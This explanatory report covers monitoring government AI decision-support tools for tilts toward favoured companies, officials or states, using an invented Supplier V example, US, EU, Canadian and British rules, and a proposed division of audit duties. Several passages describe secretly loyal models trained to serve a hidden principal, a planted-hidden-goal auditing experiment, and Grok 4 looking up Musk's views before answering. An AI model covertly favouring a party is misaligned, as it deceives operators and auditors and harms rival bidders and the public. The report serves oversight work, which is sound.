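# Monitoring government AI decision-support tools in use for drift toward favoured parties

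## What a tilt toward one party is and why single decisions hide it

A decision-support tool is software that recommends, ranks or scores options for the official who makes the decision. Public bodies use them to compare suppliers' bids, screen grant applications, pick cases for inspection and draft policy options. Many of the newer tools run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. By the time the official signs, the tool has already put the options in order and given reasons for that order.

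An AI decision-support tool can come to favour one party, meaning an identifiable company, person, political party, region or state that can gain from a recommendation. A tilt means that the tool systematically recommends in favour of one party more often than the merits of the cases explain. Drift is any change in a tool's recommendations over time, including a tilt that appears or grows after deployment. A small tilt is hard to see in single decisions. If a preference only matters when two options are about equally good, it never produces an absurd recommendation, so an official can check every case carefully, approve them all and still pass the tilt on.

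### What officials use the tools for

The United States government publishes a yearly inventory of its uses of AI. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a rise of 69%, starting from a higher count for 2024. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that about half of the entries, 1,818, had reached a pilot or full deployment.

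Many of these entries are routine back-office tasks. Agencies marked 445 of them as "high-impact", which under the current definition means that the output serves as "the principal basis" for an outcome. A tool that only advises can fall outside that definition. Brookings matched entries across the two years and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the higher risk class. In more than half of those cases, the stated reason was that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision. For more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed, agencies had not supplied all the required information on risk measures.

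Most AI in purchasing still does paperwork. Open Contracting Partnership's *AI in public procurement* (2026) describes American cities that draft requests for proposals with language models, and a pilot in San Antonio that extracts renewal dates and payment terms from contracts. Georgia Technology Authority's *AI-Powered Vendor Evaluation Lightens the Load in Government Procurement* (2025) describes a tool that scores vendors' bids, which the authority tested between January and May 2025. For each mandatory question, the tool finds the vendor's answer, rates it from "No Response" to "Excellent", writes a justification with quotations from the bid, and attaches a confidence score from 1 to 5. Human evaluators can change the scores, and they make the final choice. The document is an award submission, so its claims of success, such as cutting evaluation time by nearly half, are the authority's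 own. The authority also reports that large bids often come "with closely balanced scores", and in those cases a slight preference can decide the outcome. It sensibly removes vendors' names during the evaluation, though product names or past contracts in a bid can still identify the vendor.

US Special Operations Command told bidders for one contract that it might use AI for "highlighting areas of potential strength, weakness, or risk" in their proposals, but that only officials would make the award. In *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, the law firm Burr & Forman objected that when an agency weighs quality against price, those strengths and weaknesses are essentially the whole basis for the award. The firm also noted that, by the command's own description, the system does not save the reports it generates.

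A rougher example comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs in 2025, where an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, built a tool that marked more than 2,000 contracts as candidates for cancellation. ProPublica found that the tool had valued over a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. In a statement quoted in a letter from the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, Veterans Affairs had said that its own experts could stop any cancellation they thought harmful. An expert who opens a $35,000 contract and sees it valued at $34 million has a fair chance of noticing the error, but a tilt toward one party produces no such visible error in a single contract.

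Policy advice is harder to count, because much of it comes through general chatbots and isn't recorded in an inventory. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that when a staffer asks a chatbot for policy options, one option has to come first. It adds that offices in every branch of government use a handful of models, so a nudge too small to matter in one memo is repeated in thousands.

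### When a high share is deserved

A large share of the recommendations is not by itself evidence of a tilt. A supplier can win most of its cases because it charges less, delivers sooner or makes the only product that fits the machines an agency already owns. The share has to be compared with the party's baseline share, which is the share of eligible cases in which the tool would recommend that party if there were no tilt. An eligible case is one in which the party could properly have been recommended, so a purchase of road salt does not count for or against a company that sells desks. Suppose a supplier cuts its prices and its share goes from 20% to 23%. Its baseline share has risen and the tool is working as it should. If a supplier's service gets worse but its share stays level, a tilt may be the reason, and this is easier to miss than a change in share.

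A tilt is favour toward one party beyond what the merits explain. The merits include any criteria the agency has openly adopted, such as a legal preference for small firms, and these criteria can be political. For example, FedScoop reported from the inventory that the US Administration for Children and Families has deployed two tools from Palantir that flag job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. People may dislike that policy, but applying it is not in itself a tilt, because the agency declared it and a grantee can contest it in public or in court.

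Two better-known problems look similar. Auditors who test for unequal treatment of demographic groups compare results for women and men, say, or for older and younger applicants. A tilt toward a party has one named beneficiary, which may be a company with no sex or age at all, and a tool can treat every group of business owners alike while it hands one firm the close calls. A clean fairness audit therefore leaves the matter open. (A tilt toward a region can be both things at once, if the region's people belong largely to one ethnic group.)

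General ideological bias is a leaning toward a set of views, regardless of who benefits. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish it from hidden loyalty to an actor and consider it less worrying, because standard evaluations catch it fairly easily. A tester can ask the model a few hundred political questions and identify its leaning from the answers, but such a questionnaire won't reveal a preference for one furniture company. With political parties the two overlap, since a model that leans toward one side's views will tend to write options that suit that side's party. A tester can check whether the preference follows the view or the name by putting the rival party's name on the same proposal and seeing whether it ranks lower.

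### Supplier V

In an invented example, a government purchasing office makes 500 purchases a month with the help of a decision-support tool. Each purchase has five eligible suppliers, and Supplier V is always one of them. V is about as good as its competitors, so its baseline share is 20%, or 100 recommendations a month.

In 70% of the purchases, one bid is clearly the best and the tool recommends it, whoever sent it. The other 30%, or 150 purchases, are near-ties, where two or more options are about equally good and a small preference decides. The tilt affects only the near-ties. If V's fair share of them is also 20%, it should get 30, but with the tilt it gets 45.

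| Purchases in a month | V recommended, no tilt | V recommended, with tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 350 with a clear winner | 70 | 70 |
| 150 near-ties | 30 | 45 |
| All 500 | 100 (20%) | 115 (23%) |

The difference is 15 recommendations a month, or 180 a year. At an average of $80,000 a purchase, that comes to $14.4 million a year if officials follow the tool. Overrides, in which an official decides against the tool's recommendation, would reduce this sum, but officials have little reason to override the tool in a near-tie.

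Suppose a careful reviewer pulls 50 files at random. She should expect V to be recommended in 11 or 12 of them, where 10 would be fair. On average, the tilt changed the outcome in 1.5 of the 50, and about one sample in five contains no such file. She also can't tell which files were affected. In one, the tool put V ahead of an equally priced rival because V delivers two days sooner. In another, the rival delivers sooner, but the tool put V ahead because V's warranty is longer. Both reasons are true, and a good purchasing officer might give either. If she checks whether each recommendation was defensible, she will correctly conclude that all 50 were.

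The fault is in the pattern of which true reasons the tool cites when V is among the bidders. To see that pattern, a monitor has to look beyond the single file to the log, the stored record of what the tool received, considered and recommended, and of what the official then decided. With a log, the monitor can count V's recommendations over thousands of cases and run a statistical test to separate an excess from luck. The monitor can also replay a logged case, which means running it through the tool again, either unchanged or with one thing altered. A name swap is a replay that hides or exchanges the parties' identities and keeps everything else the same. If V wins near-ties under its own name and loses them under another, that is evidence that the tool favours V. In a blind re-decision, a person who has not seen the tool's recommendation decides the logged case afresh.

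### How a tilt gets in

Nothing in V's 23% tells the purchasing office where the extra three points came from. Several routes lead there.

- The tilt may be present from the first day. Language models learn from text in which some companies and countries turn up far more often, and in a better light, than others, and researchers have measured preferences of this sort. A monitor who only compares the tool with its own past will never see a tilt that was always there.
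- The company that supplies the underlying model may update it. Contractors had a hand in 72% of the deployed federal uses whose origin Brookings could establish, so the agency often depends on outsiders for the tool and may learn little about what a new version changes. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a new model of its Grok chatbot in July 2025, a habit of looking up Musk's opinions came with it, as The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reported.
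- Someone may change the instructions. A language-model tool works under a system prompt, a standing text that the operator places ahead of every request, and a few new words in it can move thousands of answers. Earlier that same month users had complained that Grok's answers had shifted to the right, and an outside programmer traced the shift to a system prompt that xAI had just rewritten, according to Fortune (2025).
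- Someone may alter the source documents or the stored memory. Many tools look things up in catalogues, performance reports or web pages, and some keep notes from one case to the next. Whoever can edit that material can move the recommendations without touching the model. It can happen by accident as well: Grok, asked for its surname, searched the web, found a viral meme and called itself "MechaHitler", by xAI's own account, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced.
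- Past decisions may feed back into the tool. Georgia Technology Authority presents it as an advantage that its system "continuously learns from new data to refine evaluations". Suppose V wins a few near-ties by luck. It then has more completed contracts on record, the record counts in its favour in the next near-tie, and the tilt grows with nobody intending it.
- Somebody may put the tilt in on purpose, through any of the routes above or in the training of the model itself.

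People with the best access to a tool sometimes have the strongest interest in its answers. Albania's prime minister has said that Diella, an AI system he gave the title of minister, will eventually help evaluate government tenders. *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, August 2026) reported that prosecutors accuse senior officials of the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. The accusations concern the officials and their tenders, and nobody has shown that Diella itself has favoured anyone. An IT expert told DW that there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker.

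Researchers have recently begun to study tilts that someone deliberately puts into a model, which they call secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, "without this loyalty being disclosed to operators, auditors, or users". The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. The definition also requires that somebody intentionally caused the model to serve the principal, as the summary in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* makes explicit. A preference for V that the model absorbed from web pages is therefore not a secret loyalty, although V's competitors lose the same contracts in both cases.

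Kwon and colleagues contrast secret loyalties with overt ones, such as a directive in a developer's published model specification, which regulators, customers and the press can at least dispute. They also place secret loyalties on two scales. The first runs from a loyalty that activates only on a fixed trigger to one that the model applies whenever it judges the moment right. The second runs from a single fixed action to whatever action the model thinks will best serve the principal. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term for the far end of both scales, where models scheme on an actor's behalf across many situations, and wrote that models did not yet have the awareness and agency to do this. A purchasing office still has reason for concern, because a tool can break ties for V without scheming. Such a tool sits at the near end of both scales, with V's name among the bidders as the trigger and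 the same action every time. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models, and that auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs can miss them.

### Two cases on record

The closest precedent involves a private company's medical software, so it shows how the mechanism works but not how often governments encounter it. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, made health records software that could show doctors alerts with treatment advice. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Practice Fusion admitted that it had solicited and received kickbacks from a major opioid company. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert that would lead doctors to prescribe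 more extended-release opioids. The opioid company's marketing department funded the payment and had input into the alert's design.

The civil part of the settlement covered more conduct but rests on allegations, with no finding of liability. The government claimed that drug companies had helped choose the guidelines behind the alerts, set the criteria for triggering them and in some cases drafted their wording, and that thirteen other sponsored arrangements were also meant to raise sales. MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme*, citing court documents, reports more than 230 million alerts between 2016 and 2019. At that volume, a $1 million payment comes to less than half a cent per alert.

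In each of those consultations a doctor made the decision, and a doctor who prescribed an opioid could cite the patient's pain. The prosecutors built their case on the payment and on who had designed the alert, which no doctor could see during a consultation, rather than on any one prescription. A specialist who compared an alert with the guidelines might still have found a fault, because according to the Department of Justice the alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. A tool's preference for V in near-ties would be even harder to catch, because choosing V only among equally good bids breaks no guideline in any file.

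xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and within two days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. No one has shown that anyone paid for or planned this behaviour. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced it on his first attempt by asking which side the model supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanding a one-word answer. The reasoning trace, the text the chatbot displays while it works, included a search of Musk's posts on the subject, and the answer was "Israel". Another user asked the same question and got "Palestine" after Grok 4 searched for its own earlier statements instead. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", he got a long comparison of arguments and no search for Musk's views.

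Willison first checked the system prompt, the most obvious possible cause, by having the model print it. It didn't mention Musk, and it asked for sources that represented all sides of a controversial question. His best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and searched for his views on that basis. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. It said that when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI had by then conceded that this was not the policy it wanted and was working on a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025). In the meantime it added a line to the prompt telling the model to answer from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or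 xAI.

xAI is an interested witness, though Willison had arrived at nearly the same account from outside, four days earlier. If the account is right, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty, for want of anyone who intended one, and its answers still hung on one man's opinions. Users caught it because the trace contained a search query with Musk's name in it. The purchasing officer in the invented example sees a ranking and a paragraph about warranties.

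## What the rules require and who should do the monitoring

Finding a tilt like the one toward Supplier V requires someone with access to the log, time to study it and no stake in the result. The United States, the European Union, Canada and Britain all have rules on government AI, and most of these require an agency or a supplier to monitor at least some tools after deployment. The required monitoring mainly covers safety, civil rights, performance and ideology. None of the rules requires anyone to check whether a tool favours a particular company, and a purchasing tool can fall outside the strictest rules.

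### The American memoranda

US federal agencies work under three memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees their spending and management. The central one is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include a person's or organisation's civil rights, access to programmes such as housing and credit, and access to critical government resources or services. A use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

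It is unclear whether the purchasing tool in the invented example would count as high-impact. M-25-21 lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including traffic control and loan decisions but not purchasing. The list isn't exhaustive, so the office would have to apply the definition. An $80,000 order matters to a bidder, but a bidder is selling to the government, and the definition refers to access to government resources and services. The office could also argue that the tool only advises. That argument is weak in a near-tie, where the tool's ranking may largely determine the choice, but the agency itself decides whether the tool is high-impact.

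For high-impact uses, agencies must test the tool before deployment and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must then review the assessment. Agencies must also train the operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and keep monitoring the tool. They monitor it through testing and periodic human review, "where feasible", to find harm to its performance or security, including harm that may violate privacy or civil rights law. They must design the monitoring to detect changes in the tool after deployment and in its context or data.

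That wording is broad enough to cover drift, but it sets no frequency and doesn't require agencies to count who gets recommended. An agency could comply by measuring only accuracy, and the purchasing tool would pass because each of its choices for V is defensible. Elsewhere in the memorandum, OMB defines the risks of AI more broadly, to include the fairness and lawfulness of decisions that AI merely informs, but the definition doesn't require agencies to test for those risks.

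An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular tool after finding in writing that compliance would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document their compliance, and had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply.

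OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers contracts and may be more useful to the purchasing office because its monitoring terms are not limited to high-impact uses. They apply to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025 and to older contracts that agencies have extended since then. Such a contract must let the agency evaluate the tool regularly, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself. These data should resemble the real cases, and the vendor should not have access to them. A vendor who knew the test cases could tune the tool to pass. Past purchases with the names swapped would fit these terms well.

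The provisions on updates are less strict. OMB encourages agencies to require a vendor to return to the previous version if a new one performs badly, and tells them to consider requiring notice of new features. An agency that leaves these terms out could see V's share rise without knowing that the model had changed. A footnote suggests that agencies may give credit to vendors that refrain from "self-preferencing", or giving their own products better terms. This is the closest the three memoranda come to addressing favouritism toward a company, but the footnote concerns how vendors price and sell their products, not what their tools recommend.

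The third memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, implements President Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It covers any large language model an agency buys, for any use outside national security systems. The models must be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. These rules cover a tilt toward a political party, at least if it is deliberate, but not a preference for V.

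Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a channel for complaints. Agencies may ask for more, including the system prompt and the results of paired political questions. They must also give their staff a way to report outputs that break the principles, but a user who sees one memo at a time will rarely notice a tilt. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

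### What agencies reported after the deadline

Compliance with the April deadline was uneven, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, which draws on inquiries to 28 agencies. Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. NASA told the reporters that its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in progress and the independent review as unfinished. Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had posted no update. Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy reported one, for a document search tool it had not classed as high-impact.

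Some agencies instead removed the high-impact label. Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These may have been fair corrections, but they removed the duty to monitor. Differences in the agencies' work alone do not easily explain how differently they apply the label. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* reports that Health and Human Services gave it to two of nearly 450 uses, against 59% at Veterans Affairs, though the reporters could not tell whether Health and Human Services had misclassified anything. In August the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB's list of presumed high-impact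 uses includes pre-employment screening, but the presumption applies only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision.

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, from the private data site AI Analytics, tallies OMB's combined file for 2025. Of the 445 high-impact uses, 40 have monitoring in place by the agencies' own account, 87 have it in progress, and 318 have the field left blank. A blank doesn't prove that nobody is monitoring, and the file may not include everything agencies added to their own pages in April, so the number of monitored uses could be higher. Agencies set aside the presumption of high impact for another 110 uses. None of the eight safeguards in the tally concerns which parties a tool recommends, so even a complete set of answers would not answer the question about V.

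### Europe, Canada and Britain

The monitoring duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must also assign competent people to oversee the system and must monitor how it operates. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, to check that it still complies with the Act.

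Under these articles, the purchasing office would have a log, and two organisations would be obliged to check the tool. However, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, policing, border control and eligibility for public benefits, leaves out public purchasing. The Act also treats risk mainly as harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and a furniture company losing a few orders does not fit that description well. Where the Act does apply, six months of logs is a short record for detecting drift. The invented office would log 3,000 purchases in that time, but if the tilt had developed over two years, there would be no purchases from before it to compare them with.

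The duties are also not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make or support administrative decisions, so it applies to an advisory tool even when an official signs the decision. Departments complete an impact assessment that places the system at one of four levels, with more duties at higher levels. They must also monitor outcomes on a schedule, to guard against unintended results and to check that the system complies with the law. A tilt toward favoured parties is an unintended result for the department, though the directive doesn't name it. However, the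 directive deals with decisions about a programme's clients, so it suits a tool that ranks grant applications better than one that ranks bids.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central departments to publish a record of tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect. A losing bidder could learn from such a record that the tool exists, who is responsible for it and how officials use it, but not how often it recommends V. The Procurement Act 2023 addresses the problem more directly, although it isn't an AI law. Under section 12, a public buyer must treat suppliers the same unless a difference between them justifies different treatment. Favouring V would breach that duty whatever the cause. But the Act doesn't oblige the buyer to test its software, and a rival that sees only its own lost bid has no evidence to support a challenge.

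### The lack of a standard method

An agency that wanted to go beyond these rules would find little agreed practice to follow. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, surveyed the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the report as AI 800-4. They held three workshops in the spring of 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and they reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks into themes. The report divides monitoring into six categories:

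- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether it maintains a steady service
- human factors, such as how transparent it is to the people who use it
- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with laws and directives
- large-scale impacts on people and society.

Favouritism toward a party has no category of its own. It could fall under functionality, since a purchasing tool that prefers V is not working as intended, or under compliance where the law requires equal treatment. A secret loyalty could also count as a security problem. An agency that assigns these categories to different teams would have to decide which team checks for favouritism.

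Participants told Rao and colleagues that the field lacks trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools, and that it is often unclear what to measure. They also had trouble setting baselines, detecting drift and finding data with known right answers. The last problem is particularly serious when monitoring for a tilt, because a near-tie has no single right answer. One participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures were so common. The report is good evidence that practitioners lack a shared method, but it doesn't test any method, so an agency can't use it to judge how well a particular one would work.

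For now each agency has to write its own procedure. In the law review article *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler (2025) calls the governance tools that turn broad principles into working structures and procedures "intermediate instruments". A written monitoring plan that lists the parties, the tests and the people who run them would be one such instrument.

### What each monitor can see

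Several bodies could do the monitoring. They differ in what they can see and in which results would be unwelcome to them.

| Monitor | What it can see | Tilt it has reason to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Office that uses the tool | Every case, the full files, and overrides | Toward a supplier it likes or already depends on |
| Agency's AI officer | The agency's tools, contracts, logs and test results | In a tool the officer promoted, or toward the agency's leaders |
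| Supplier of the tool | The system prompt and updates, and the model itself if the supplier built it | Toward itself, its owners or its business partners |
| Inspector general | The agency's records, payments and staff | Toward whoever can dismiss the inspector |
| National audit office | Records from many agencies | Toward the majority in the legislature it answers to |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Toward whoever pays for the audit |

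The purchasing office knows things that the log doesn't record, such as that V's last three deliveries came late, but it also has the least time. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An office that adopted a tool because it was short of staff is unlikely to look hard for reasons to stop using it.

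The AI officer has a wider view but also a conflict of interest, because under M-25-21 the same official promotes AI across the agency and oversees the monitoring of its high-impact uses. Suppliers are best placed to spot changes, since they know when they rewrote a prompt or moved to a new model. But a cloud company whose tool recommends cloud services has an interest in the result, and few companies will publish a finding that their product was biased.

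Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, can question how an agency classifies its tools. In April 2026 the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses of AI. In September its inspector general concluded that the agency needed better classification of such uses and a board to govern AI, as FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported. Inspectors general can also trace payments, as prosecutors did in the Practice Fusion case, and so could find kickbacks that no statistical test of recommendations would reveal. Their weakness is that their jobs are insecure, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them at once in January 2025.

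A national audit office is more independent of the president. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and has a legal right to agencies' records. When GAO reviewed generative AI at 12 agencies, its evidence included AI inventories from 11 of them and challenges the agencies reported. This material can show where agencies use AI, but it would not reveal whether a tool favours certain parties.

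Outside auditors can bring skills that an agency lacks, but they depend on others for access. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. Only teams with access to the model's training data and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) succeeded, and the team that could only question the model failed. The auditors did not know what goal to look for, which made their task harder than checking whether a tool favours a particular supplier.

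### The case for a monitor outside the executive

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that an executive branch cannot be relied on to find bias in its own favour. It accepts that federal testers, such as NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, have good reason to look for a model that favours its developer or a foreign state, but argues that they have no such reason to look for one that favours the president or the head of their own agency. AI companies depend on the same executive branch for contracts, chip export licences, antitrust decisions and security approvals. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. The foundation argues that no official would need to ask for a favourable model, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate its preferences.

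The commentary cites as a precedent the pressure that Biden White House officials put on social media companies to remove posts. Two courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them on standing without ruling on the merits. The commentary offers no case in which an executive branch obtained a biased model, so its argument rests on incentives. M-26-04 gives that argument some support, because OMB, which is part of the president's own office, wrote the neutrality standard, agencies under the president apply it, and a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The order behind the memo is titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", so vendors can have little doubt about which kind of bias this administration worries about most.

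Defenders of the executive can reply that an elected administration is entitled to review the tools its staff use. The Foundation for American Innovation agrees, and adds that any administration should do so. This argument can justify declared preferences, such as the instruction in OMB's memoranda to buy American AI where the law allows, but not undeclared ones. If the purchasing tool settled near-ties in favour of firms owned by donors to the governing party, no policy would justify it, and reviewers who answer to the same government would have little to gain by running the test.

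A more practical objection is that audit bodies lack the access and the skills. This objection is a serious one for the foundation's full proposal that Congress give GAO or a new body the authority to test commercial models for loyalty to officials. Such testing may require access to model weights and training data, along with specialists whom agencies already struggle to hire, as participants told Rao and colleagues. The objection is much weaker for a single tool. To check for a tilt toward V, an auditor needs the log, permission to query the tool and a competent statistician. This check only covers parties the auditor thinks to test, so loyalty to someone nobody suspects could go undetected.

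Evaluators can also misuse their access. The Foundation for American Innovation calls evaluation "dual-use" because the access that lets a government verify a model also lets it influence how the model behaves. It makes this point about the executive, but the danger remains if the legislature does the work, since legislators also have parties and donors. Narrower access can reduce this risk. An evaluator can work from a copy of the log and a query account that records every query and can't edit the tool, and can publish the findings. An evaluator could still call the supplier privately to influence the tool, which is a reason to have more than one evaluator.

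The foundation's argument therefore holds only for tilts toward the executive, its members and their friends. The agency is better placed than a distant auditor to monitor for a tilt toward V, an ordinary company with no friends in office, because it has the files and loses money if it overpays.

### A workable division of duties

It makes sense to leave the routine checks to people close to the tool, and to give the awkward ones to people whom the favoured party can't reward or dismiss. For the invented purchasing office, the work could be divided like this:

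- The purchasing office keeps the log and records its reasons for each override. It does not run or grade the tests.
- The supplier gives notice before it changes the model, the system prompt or the sources the tool consults, and keeps the previous version available for comparison. It also discloses its owners and business partners. It never sees the test cases.
- The agency's AI officer counts the recommendations for each party every month, and arranges name swaps every quarter and after each change. The results go to the agency's leadership and the inspector general at the same time, so that nobody can hold them back.
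- The inspector general receives a separate copy of the log directly from the system and repeats the tests once a year on cases of its own choosing. If a tilt appears, it looks into payments and contacts.
- The national audit office tests for tilts toward the governing party, senior officials and their associates, and reports to the legislature. It also compares agencies that use the same model, because a preference too small to detect in one office may show up across twenty.
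- An outside auditor examines the model itself when the other tests can't explain a result. The audit office chooses and pays the auditor.

A US agency could set up most of this now. M-25-22 already requires it to secure the right to test, and it can add contract terms that provide for notice of changes and a return to the previous version. GAO could start with the logs agencies hold, but to test the commercial models it would probably need the new authority that the foundation wants Congress to grant.

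Small public bodies can't staff such an arrangement. A town that makes 40 purchases a month has no inspector general, and its log would grow as much in a year as the invented office's log does in a month. The town could send its log to a state or regional auditor, who would pool it with logs from other towns that use the same tool before testing.

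## Which parties to watch for and how large a tilt to expect

Before counting recommendations, the agency needs a written watch list of parties whose share of recommendations it will check, and a figure for the smallest tilt worth finding. The list can include parties that would gain from being recommended and have some way to influence the tool. To set the figure, the agency can use published measurements of which companies and countries language models favour. Most of these measurements come from shopping and programming, and the size of the tilt varies widely with the setting.

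### Who belongs on the list

| Party | Why a tool might favour it | Where to find the names |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the underlying model, with its investors and partners | The developer controls training and updates | Company filings, partnership announcements |
| Integrator, the firm that built the tool around the model | It writes the system prompt and chooses the sources | The contract and its list of subcontractors |
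| Incumbent suppliers | The model has read more about them, and they have longer records | Spending data from past years |
| Officeholders and their associates | They can put pressure on the agency or the supplier | Financial disclosures, donor records |
| Political parties | Their members run or oversee the agency | Election authorities |
| Foreign states and the firms they own | They may influence the developer or feature heavily in its training text | Ownership records, security lists |

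Which rows matter depends on what the tool does. The political party rows matter for a tool that drafts policy options, but probably not for one that buys desks. AI developers' investors are easy to overlook. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so an agency that uses a tool built on Anthropic's Claude to compare cloud contracts should watch Amazon and Google as well as Anthropic. Amazon also sells office supplies, so an office that mostly buys furniture and paper should watch it too.

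An agency's own staff are badly placed to list the associates of the people who run it. The audit office that tests for tilts toward senior officials should draw up and keep that part of the list, and the tool's supplier should not see any of it.

### Treating one owner as one party

Supplier V might bid through two subsidiaries and sell other goods through a reseller. If the purchasing office counts each name separately, 15 extra recommendations a month could show up as five under each name, and none of the three would look unusual.

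To prevent this, the office can give each party one identifier and attach every name that might appear in a bid or source document, including trading names, brands and web addresses. It can then use ownership declarations and company registers to trace each bidder to whoever controls it, and group the bidders that share an owner. An investor with a small stake doesn't control the company, so it is better to mark the two as related than to merge them. Each link needs dates because companies change hands, and a purchase should be attributed to whoever owned the bidder at the time.

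The office should still keep the name shown to the tool. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 language models pieces of content with the same meaning but different source labels, and asked them to pick the better one. Many of the models treated a source's names much alike, but there were exceptions. In one small OpenAI model, Associated Press Fact Check won 80% of its comparisons under its own name but only 53% under its X handle. A tool might likewise favour V by name but show no tilt toward a subsidiary it doesn't connect with V. Pooling the two would then understate the tilt toward V, so the monitor should count results by name as well as by owner.

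Common ownership also changes a party's fair share. If V's owner also owned another of the five bidders, and all five were about equally good, the pair's fair share would be 40%.

### A short list or a long one

Each party added to the watch list is another chance of a false alarm, so the monitor needs a stricter test, which makes a real tilt harder to detect. But a shorter list is more likely to leave out the party being favoured. In the Practice Fusion case, a monitor who watched only for the software company's own products would have missed the opioid maker that paid for the alert.

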